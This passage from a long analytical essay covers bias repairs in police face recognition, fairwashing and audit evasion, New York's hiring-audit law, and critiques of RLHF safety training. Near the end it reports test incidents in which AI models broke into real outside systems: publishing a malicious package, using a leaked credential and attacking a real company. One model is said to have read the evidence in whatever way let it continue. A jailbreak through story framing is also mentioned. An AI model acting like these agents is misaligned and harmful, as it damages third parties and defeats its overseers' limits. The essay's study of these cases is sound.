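Microsoft's decision fits the legitimacy argument badly. Microsoft had almost closed the measured gap in its gender classifier nearly two years earlier, yet the repair did not protect its police business. The protests were about how police treat Black people, which a better gender classifier did not address. But the 2019 tests had just shown how uneven identification still was, so people could still object to the bias too. The episode would be stronger evidence against the argument if the companies had withdrawn a product that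 identified people from all groups equally well.

### Expansion in Britain

British police have used face recognition since 2017, according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use*. Live systems scan the faces of people who walk past a camera and compare them with a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare a picture, such as one from a crime scene, with photographs police already hold. The Police National Database contains more than 19 million custody photographs, and forces have been able to search it by face since 2014.

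The software scores how similar two faces are and returns the candidates above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but police also miss some true ones. Wilding and Boffey (2025), in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported what happened when police chiefs tried to reduce bias by raising the threshold.

In September 2024 the chiefs learned of a review by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. It had found that the database software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order ended the following month.

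The public heard about the bias over a year later. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports the laboratory's false-positive rates at a low threshold. These rates are the share of searches that return a candidate when the right person is not in the database, and they were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it too had only just found out.

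Here police gave up a repair because it made the system less useful to them. The companies' repairs in 2018, by contrast, made the product both fairer and better for its buyers. The legitimacy argument seems to hold only if the repair preserves what the operator wants from the system. If it doesn't, an operator who can tolerate the criticism has little reason to make the repair.

Replacement software was already on the way. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). The laboratory had found settings at which the new software was highly accurate and its performance did not vary significantly between demographic groups. The Home Office said the findings would inform the national rollout.

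On the same day, the Home Office opened a public consultation on a law for the technology. In the foreword to its paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the policing minister argued that use "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific legal framework. A supporter quoted in a Home Office announcement said that the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory" and hoped that the consultation would speed up its use. These remarks follow the sequence that the legitimacy argument predicts, in which the removal of bias becomes a reason for police to go ahead with the system.

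The expansion continued in 2026. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised independent bias tests, a watchdog and a law requiring proportionate use. It mentioned £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras, and described the new database software as "without bias". Forces can introduce that software from 2027, although in 2025 the Home Office had expected it to be operating in 2026.

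Officials relied more on arrests than on fairness to justify live facial recognition. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, while more than 470,000 people walked past them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). London's police then planned similar cameras for the West End and Soho. The expansion went ahead despite weak results from a railway police trial, which had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). Police in Western Australia also ran a three-month live trial, which they credited with making the community safer, according to McConvey's *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (2026).

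### Did the other objections lose force?

The British record also bears on the first and third premises. Bias does not seem to be the main reason people are uneasy about police use of face recognition. In a British survey for the data protection regulator, the ICO, 49% of respondents thought face recognition might work less well for some groups, but the strongest predictors of discomfort with police use were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and police relying too much on the technology.

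Campaigners also have objections that better accuracy would not resolve. The human rights group Liberty opposes any use of facial recognition at protests, because people who expect to be identified may stay away. An accurate system could deter them more than an unreliable one. The privacy group Big Brother Watch begins its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) with the technology's intrusiveness and the lack of specific legislation.

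Officials still take these objections seriously, but mostly as reasons for regulation. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster wrote that live face recognition conflicts directly with fundamental human rights. Webster also welcomed the planned law, which could provide safeguards while letting police make the best lawful use of the technology. The promise of a law did more than any repair to the software to turn an objection that might have supported a ban into a list of conditions.

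Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reported that Scotland's government, by contrast, wants to make sure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before deployments start. Legality can therefore still delay a system after it has done well in bias tests, so the third premise is too strong as a general rule. In England and Wales, the other objections remained after the repair but did not prevent expansion, and they had not prevented it before the repair either.

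### What repairs and audits are worth anyway

A defender of repairs can argue that leaving errors in place as an argument against the system uses the people they harm as a means of persuasion. At the laboratory's low threshold, about 550 of every 10,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database would wrongly return a candidate, compared with 4 of every 10,000 for white people. Trained staff check the candidates, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. In a separate case involving live cameras, police held the anti-knife-crime campaigner Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

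The benefit depends on how much police use the repaired system. If the error rate falls to a tenth but the number of searches rises twentyfold, the 550 wrong results become 1,100. A repair also doesn't help people who are correctly identified but should not have been identified at all, such as peaceful protesters. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments, which found that African-Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face searches. Better matching would spare some of them a false accusation but make surveillance of others more effective.

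Audits have also helped opponents of face recognition. Shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, used it in letters to federal agencies. Several cities, including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, restricted or banned the technology in those years. Measuring bias thus often made deployment harder at first. But Raji and Buolamwini warned that threats to privacy and civil liberties do not diminish as accuracy gaps close. Opponents who rely only on the measurements have a weaker case once the figures improve, so a campaign against surveillance needs other arguments from the start.

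The conclusion of the legitimacy argument is also a claim about what would have happened without the repair. To show that a repair led to deployment, one would need something like a police force that rejected a system because of bias, then adopted it after a successful test, with little else changed. There is no such case in Britain. Ministers announced the bias tests together with new funding, arrest figures and a promised law, and police were using face recognition long before any of these. The repair gave ministers another argument for expansion, but nobody has shown that the expansion depended on it.

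## What is fairwashing, and how far can audits prevent it?

Fairwashing means promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. If repairing a system can help it win acceptance, as the legitimacy argument holds, a repair that only appears to work can too. Independent audits, the usual safeguard, make some false claims harder to sustain. But they cover only the cases and measures selected for them, and the audited company often decides whether to publish the result. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and its experience suggests that employers seldom need to cheat in an audit, because they have easier ways to avoid an unwelcome result.

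### From explanations to debiasing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the word for misusing explanations to make an unfair model appear fair. Outsiders often cannot see how a model reaches its decisions, so a company may offer them a simpler account. They showed that a company can produce an account that looks faithful to the model and appears fair, even when the model is unfair.

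*Fair Enough?* (2023), by Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, most of them data scientists at an Italian bank, notes that the idea extends easily to techniques for making algorithms fair. For instance, a vendor could apply hard debiasing to its word vectors and advertise that they contain no gender bias. The claim would be true by the projection measure, even though Gonen and Goldberg found that such vectors still contain gender associations.

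A company can also use debiasing to cheat an audit, by applying a fairness repair only to the auditor's cases instead of to everyone. To deceive the auditor, it has to make its answers look fair while changing as few of them as possible. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that standard fairness repairs already solve this problem, and they used four such repairs to cheat in simulated audits.

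"Ethics washing" is an older and broader term than "fairwashing". It refers to companies using ethics to look responsible, for example by publishing principles or appointing an advisory board with no power over products. Such gestures often give outsiders nothing to measure, whereas fairwashing usually involves a claim about a particular model, which someone with enough access could test. "Safety-washing" is the corresponding charge about safety.

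### Deceit, selection and honest error

Aïvodji and colleagues were thinking of a dishonest company that fears an audit, but their definition does not require dishonesty, because people can promote a false perception that they hold themselves.

Clear cases of deliberate deceit are hard to find, partly because successful deceit stays hidden. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two disputes over Meta's work with outside scientists. In one, the scientists received inconsistent data. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study than before it. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

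A company can report selectively without publishing a false figure. IBM's low error rate for darker-skinned women, for example, counted only the answers that its program gave with high confidence. Companies can also choose which groups to compare. As Regoli and colleagues explain, a lender may find no gap between applicants under 30 and those over 60, although applicants aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. A company could try many such comparisons and publish the most flattering ones.

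An engineer can also publish every result and still be wrong, for example by checking only the projection score and sincerely reporting that hard debiasing has removed gender bias. Regoli and colleagues describe such cases as misplaced trust and reserve "fairwashing" for cherry-picking. That usage seems better, since "washing" implies that someone knew the claim was misleading. But the engineer's sincerity does not help a rejected applicant, and a vendor that keeps advertising a score after researchers have discredited it is harder to excuse.

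### What an audit certifies

An auditor usually checks a sample of decisions and has to trust that the company will treat everyone else in the same way. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated what can happen if it does not. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and assumed that the company may change any decision the auditor has not checked. The gap can then still grow by at least

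(N − B) / s,

where B is the number of cases the auditor checks, N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, and s is the size of the larger group.

Suppose the company approves 500 people in each of two groups of 1,000, so there is no gap. To favour the first group as much as possible, it would approve the 500 people it had refused there and refuse the 500 it had approved in the second group. That reverses 1,000 decisions, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 of those 1,000 decisions, 100 in each group, the company cannot reverse them without contradicting the audit. It can still approve 900 people in the first group and only 100 in the second, a gap of 0.8.

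This worst case assumes a one-off audit and a hostile company that can use any model, however complicated. A real vendor also has to sell a useful product, and few employers would want a filter that rejected nearly everyone in one group regardless of merit. When Verma and colleagues tried the attack with ordinary models, the gap grew much less than in theory. On records of criminal defendants, a company using a simple model could cheat very little once the auditor checked more than about 50 cases.

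Auditors do better if they have private knowledge of the task. They can collect cases for which they know the right answer and become suspicious if the company gets too many wrong. But the company must not know what the auditor knows, or it can choose answers that look both fair and honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of 100 to 5,000 cases in four set-ups. In the easiest, recognising smiles in photographs, larger audits eventually left no room for hidden unfairness. In the other three, some unfairness stayed hidden even in the largest audits. Hiring is probably closer to these three, since people often disagree about who the best applicant was.

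### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

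The auditor must be independent of the employer and calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the federal 80% guideline corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.3, though it may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

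The employer also decides whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same résumé filter and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checks and follow-up emails, the count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

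The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, or may have decided that theirs was not covered. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have put the report where the students could not find it. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

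A year later, a public tracker listed only 25 companies with posted audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, a trade body for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless".

### Almost perfect scores

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the Cornell team asked about it.

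Employers have a financial reason to do this. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would give the applicants' lawyers evidence they might otherwise never get. An employer's lawyers may therefore advise it to risk the fine.

If that happened, New York's law produced selective reporting across a whole market. Each posted report could be accurate, but together they would make hiring tools look fairer than they were. *Null Compliance* treats this as likely but unproven, because better tools or measurement errors could also explain the high ratios. The sample is also small, since only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct.

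The reports also had gaps. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because figures for very small groups are unreliable. As a result, employers don't have to report how they treat the smallest groups. Employers omitted a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups. An audit of the property company Lendlease by the auditing firm Holistic AI gave no ratios for race or ethnicity.

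### Whose audit is it?

Several of the 18 reports were identical because employers had posted the one their software vendor supplied. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and a vendor would rather pay for one audit than have each customer arrange its own. Whether an employer may rely on a vendor's audit is disputed. City rules let an employer use data pooled from several of the vendor's customers if it contributes its own data. *Null Compliance* holds that each employer must still publish a separate report.

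An invented example shows why this matters. Two employers use the same filter with different settings.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a perfect score even though both employers score well below 0.8. In a version of the portability trap, Employer A might post the vendor's report in good faith and never learn that its own shortlists favour men.

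Vendors' audits still have advantages. A vendor can give an auditor access to its training data and software, which an employer and its auditor usually cannot inspect. A small employer may also have too few applicants to calculate meaningful ratios. But a vendor that commissions an audit chooses and pays the auditor, and it needs a good score to sell the product. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit satisfies the law.

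### Who checks the audits?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law.

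The department had also examined 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. It had rarely consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Even among the few employers that posted audits, therefore, many may not have complied with the law.

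Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations were real. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to find out why so few people complained, to set up a way to look for violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

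Sources disagree on whether the department had to rely on complaints. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive investigations and the department rarely conducted them. Complaints are in any case a poor way to find hidden audits, because applicants who never learn that a program ranked them have no reason to complain.

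Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. However, the department's main campaigns have included pricing and subscriptions, and even with more inspectors, employers would still be free to decide that a tool falls outside the law.

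### What a stricter law could fix

*Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the score. Employers would send their audits to a public register in a standard format. Together, these changes would make selective reporting much harder, because a missing report from an employer that uses such a system would show that it had broken the law. They would do less to prevent deceit, because catching it requires repeated checks on the decisions an employer actually makes.

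The study also suggests a minimum impact ratio. This would stop employers from complying just by publishing a very low score, but it would increase the pressure to reach the threshold by any available means, including choosing convenient data. A minimum could also lead an employer that reached 0.8 in every category to conclude, sincerely but wrongly, that its hiring was fair. The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks applicants who would do the job well, and the required audits do not cover how it treats disabled or older applicants.

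Even in its present form, the law may have helped one employer out of the solutionism trap, which the law's critics would welcome. The employer told the Cornell team that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. The law had made it consider whether it needed the tool there. Human recruiters presumably now judge its New York applicants, and no law requires an audit of those recruiters.

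## Do the same objections apply to the safety training of language models?

Developers who train a chatbot to be "harmless" have a vaguer target than New York's auditors, who have a defined measure, the impact ratio. Some developers have let hired workers decide what "harmless" means. Many of the objections to debiasing therefore apply to safety training, and studies of racial bias in trained models support some of them. But safety training changes what a system does when people use it, which editing word vectors often failed to do. Some of the dangers it addresses, such as a model pursuing a task recklessly, also come partly from the model itself.

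### Letting the raters decide

In 2021 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these terms partly because they were "simple and memorable", and other developers widely adopted them. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that developers trained models towards these goals without settling what the words meant. They quote a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers said they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

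Suppose a user asks how many painkillers would be dangerous. One worker prefers a plain answer because it could prevent an accident, and another prefers a refusal because it could prevent a suicide. The reward model learns from both choices, so the finished chatbot follows some mixture of two unwritten policies.

The Anthropic researchers left the words undefined because they were testing a training technique, and a definition from the company would have replaced the workers' values with its own. But the 2021 proposal had warned that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. A developer can hardly do that without knowing how the workers understood the words.

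The workers paid to rate answers may not be giving their own opinions. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that these workers have an incentive to guess what their employers, who are mostly American or at least Western, want to see. Some reportedly pass the work to a chatbot. Length and grammar also influence ratings. In an experiment by Wu and Aji, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

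In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model, instead of human raters, judged which of two answers was "less harmful". Another objection, from Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, is that this comparison tolerates harm as long as the alternative is worse.

The mathematics of reward models supports this objection, because the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 3 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of −3 and −5. Comparisons can teach a reward model which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable. A developer can avoid this problem by including a refusal in each pair or by judging some answers against a fixed standard, so the objection applies to relying on comparisons alone.

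Refusals can also do harm. A chatbot trained to avoid harm might refuse to explain how to "kill" a process (stop a running program) on a Linux computer, which is merely annoying. But it might also refuse to tell a story about a trans person. That refusal is a representational harm, because it suggests that trans people are an improper subject.

The raters also judge each answer without knowing who will read it or what that person will do next. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is dangerous, but someone in despair could use the same figure for self-harm. This is the framing trap again, applied to safety instead of fairness. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite research that traces many harms of language models to how organisations and people use them, which a rater comparing two texts cannot see.

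Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make a related point about flattery. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a correct one, and reward models trained on their choices sometimes score such answers higher. Agreement that is harmless when a user describes their taste in music can be disastrous when they describe a plan to hurt themselves, and news organisations have reported chatbots encouraging suicide. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much RLHF contributed to a particular case.

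They also accept that feedback has improved language models, but claim that it is "deeply insufficient" for safety and may be counterproductive if developers treat it as a complete solution. Although Casper and co-authors had already catalogued the technical limits of RLHF in 2023, the sociotechnical critique would still apply if engineers overcame all of them.

### A reliable part in an unsafe system

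Several of these critics draw on system safety, a branch of engineering developed for complex machinery such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the operators, managers and rules, and that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). One of their examples is a subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version worked differently in important ways, Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The subsystem's record in the tanker may have been sound, but it wasn't evidence about an airliner whose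 pilots did not know how the subsystem behaved.

Kroll and colleagues treat benchmark scores for "fairness", "bias", "safety" and "alignment" alike, as descriptions of a component. They consider good scores necessary but not enough to establish that the system around the model is safe. If they are right, the critique of debiasing applies with little change to safety training, since both produce a better component and leave open what people will do with it.

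Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who also worked on *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, directed this argument at the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks and remedies by 96 experts. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that the experts confuse safety with reliability. They define safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Their definition of a "system" includes models and technical parts such as interfaces and filters, but not the people who use it or the rules they work under.

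Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It isn't sufficient because an accurate face recognition system will reliably help malicious users persecute people. It isn't necessary because people can prepare for errors. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but airlines can update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Similarly, a chatbot's frequent mistakes could do little harm if someone competent checks every answer, while even rare mistakes could do serious damage if nobody does.

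The disagreement is smaller than Dobbe's title implies. The experts recommended system safety approaches, which Dobbe welcomes, though he regrets that their summary leaves this out. The experts' definition of safety also mentions misuse and damaging failures in high-stakes settings, neither of which depends on the model alone. The dispute is mostly about emphasis, which matters if governments fund tests of models and neglect the hospitals, schools and offices that use the models.

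Dobbe also objects to describing harm from a model's malfunction as "unintended harm". Ordinary users may not foresee the malfunction, but a developer that has documented it can. Calling the harm unintended then shifts responsibility from the developer to users who didn't know about the problem.

### The curse of flexibility

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, coined the phrase "curse of flexibility" for a problem peculiar to software. Software developers face no physical limit like the strength of steel, which restricts what a bridge designer can attempt, so they can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do, or even what it should not do. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure encourages them to add a patch instead of rethinking the design.

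Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of this curse. Its developers sell it for almost any purpose, so nobody can list in advance what it must and must not do in every setting. On this view, RLHF is one more patch, because the company first builds a model that can produce nearly anything and then trains it to avoid some outputs.

As a remedy, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues propose that developers stop building overly large general-purpose models and focus on smaller ones with limited purposes. A hospital that wants software to summarise discharge letters could state exactly what each summary must contain, test the software on its own letters, and decide who checks the results. Small models would also use less computing power and could suit local needs better.

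The proposal has drawbacks that its supporters do not weigh. Each use would need its own data, testing and maintenance, which a large hospital might be able to afford but a village clinic might not. Speakers of small languages, whom Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues rightly describe as badly served by today's large models, might not be able to afford them either. Users would also lose help with requests that no designer foresaw, and many would presumably take those requests to a general chatbot anyway.

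Limiting a system's purpose also does not prevent the harms that fairness scholars first described, which arose in résumé filters, police face recognition and programs for detecting abusive tweets. Because a résumé filter has a narrow task, an employer can state what it should do, but the employer may still state the wrong thing or ignore the results.

Dobbe's own version is easier to defend because it concerns safety-critical settings. In those settings, the expense of building a specialized model is small compared with the damage an accident could do, and engineers already know how to write strict requirements. It is much less clear that someone who wants help with a cover letter would be safer with a model that can only write cover letters.

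A more modest suggestion is to give raters some of the missing context. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see simulated consequences of an exchange before they judge it. A rater might learn, for instance, that a user followed confident advice and lost money. The method keeps the general-purpose model and improves the feedback, though a simulation can only include consequences that somebody thought of.

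### Bias that survives training

If safety training works only on the surface, models that have learned to avoid openly biased statements should still make biased associations. Some of the best-known evidence that they do comes from studies of dialect. In 1960 psychologists devised the matched-guise test, in which people hear the same passage in two accents and describe the speakers. Since the content is identical, any difference in the descriptions reflects the listeners' attitudes to the accents.

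Valentin Hofmann and co-authors adapted the test for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave then-current models texts in African-American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and compared the traits the models associated with the speakers. The models associated strongly negative traits with speakers of African-American English, but their explicit statements about African-Americans were much more positive. Models trained with RLHF appeared to have the strongest covert bias.

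Hofmann and co-authors compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides RLHF. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) therefore did the training themselves in *Aligning to What?*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that Meta lets anyone download, on preferences that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. Of their three methods, RLOO is full RLHF with a reward model, while DPO and ORPO train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

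They inserted a tweet into a sentence that ended "He is" and recorded how probable the model made each of a list of personality traits as the next words. For a trait t, the association score is

q(t) = average of log [ p(t after African-American English) / p(t after standard American English) ].

A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. If the model makes "lazy" twice as probable after the African-American version of every tweet, the score for "lazy" is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers measured overt bias by naming the person's race instead of using dialect.

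Before any training, Llama 3 associated both the most unfavourable and the most favourable traits with African-American English, and neutral traits with standard English. This pattern remained after all three methods. The table shows how far DPO moved the trait scores on average. Positive numbers mean a shift towards African-American English or African-Americans.

| Model | Average change, dialect only | Average change, race named |
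|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.175 | −0.365 |
| Llama 3, first trained to follow instructions | 0.053 | −0.032 |
| Llama 3, preferences translated into African-American English | 0.157 | 0.007 |
| Mistral | 0.044 | −0.116 |

A change of 0.175 means the typical probability ratio rose by about 19%, and a change of 0.053 means it rose by about 5%. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that first training a model to follow instructions, as developers commonly do, makes its biases harder to shift. But these averages mix good and bad traits, so they measure how much the associations moved, not whether they got worse. The figure of −0.365 is also uncertain, because few words name a race and the results varied a lot between traits.

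An earlier abstract of *Aligning to What?* stated that in most cases RLHF worsened both overt and covert bias or left them relatively unchanged. The full paper's milder claim, that RLHF changed bias marginally overall and increased covert bias in some cases, fits the evidence better. The small models tested also showed overt bias. When the prompt named a race, the traits they associated most strongly with African-Americans were unfavourable on average.

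Barnhart and colleagues also looked at Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained far more heavily than they could. Its dialect scores came closest to a flat line, the shape they expect of an unbiased model. But nearly the whole line was below zero, so the model associated most traits, good and bad, with standard English. More training had evidently changed the associations without making them equal.

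The study found that training for harmlessness mostly does not remove dialect bias as a side effect. It did not test training aimed at dialect bias, for which hardly any data exist. The researchers also adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and took all their dialect samples from social media. Nearly every model associated African-American English with less prestigious jobs when the two sets of tweets had different content, but the difference in content may explain some of that.

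Xuechunzi Bai and co-authors found a similar split in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025). They gave eight safety-trained models word-association tasks and asked them to make choices about people. The models could pass explicit tests of bias but still showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) proposes an explanation in its subtitle, "Alignment Increases Implicit Bias by Reducing Awareness of Race". A model that has learned to avoid the subject of race may also fail to detect when race is influencing its answer. This resembles Caliskan and colleagues' worry about "fairness through blindness". Newer models that reason before they answer may do better, since the 2026 paper on inference-time reasoning reports that such reasoning reduces some implicit bias. Most of these results come from models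 that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how much covert bias the best current models have.

The parallel with Gonen and Goldberg's experiments is clear, and the same reply applies. A higher probability for "lazy" after a tweet is not in itself a harm, and it may predict what a program does as poorly as WEAT scores often did. So the tests in which models choose between people, or match speakers to jobs, matter more than the tests that measure only associations.

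### Changing what a system does

The comparison between debiasing and safety training starts to fail here, because safety training comes near the end of development and acts on the answers that users will read. If it makes a chatbot less likely to write a convincing threat, fewer people will get one from that chatbot. Word vectors affect people only through the programs that use them, and fine-tuning can undo an early repair, as it apparently did in Steed and colleagues' experiment.

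The effect is incomplete, because users can get around it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite a case in which a model refused a direct request for a napalm recipe but supplied one when the user invented a story in which the recipe seemed helpful. Still, this kind of evidence is about what the system does for a user, unlike a bias score on vectors.

Selbst and colleagues' call for caution also applies more to some questions than to others. People disagree about which jokes are offensive and when a chatbot should discuss suicide, so letting raters use their own judgement on those questions is a serious weakness. It is a minor weakness when the question is whether a chatbot should help a stranger make napalm, because hardly anyone thinks it should.

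Some harms do not depend on what a user does with an answer. Developers now let models act as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent can damage a stranger's system without any user asking it to. Whether it does so depends partly on how the model behaves when it runs into an obstacle, which training can change.

### When test models entered real systems

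In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases from tests of its models' hacking ability. In these tests, a model must find a hidden piece of data on an invented network. The testers had told the models there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models broke into real outside systems, in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

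In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or similar credential that the model used to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it worked out that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident, which Anthropic has not yet studied as closely.

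The error let the models reach real systems, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also explains some of the confusion, since the models had been given wrong information about where they were. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything was simulated.

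Anthropic withdrew that judgement after further experiments, in which it restarted the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, stronger evidence that the system was real should have stopped it. Such evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the results of its actions without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

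Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. All three had the same opportunity to cause harm, so the setting cannot explain the difference. The rates may not carry over to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

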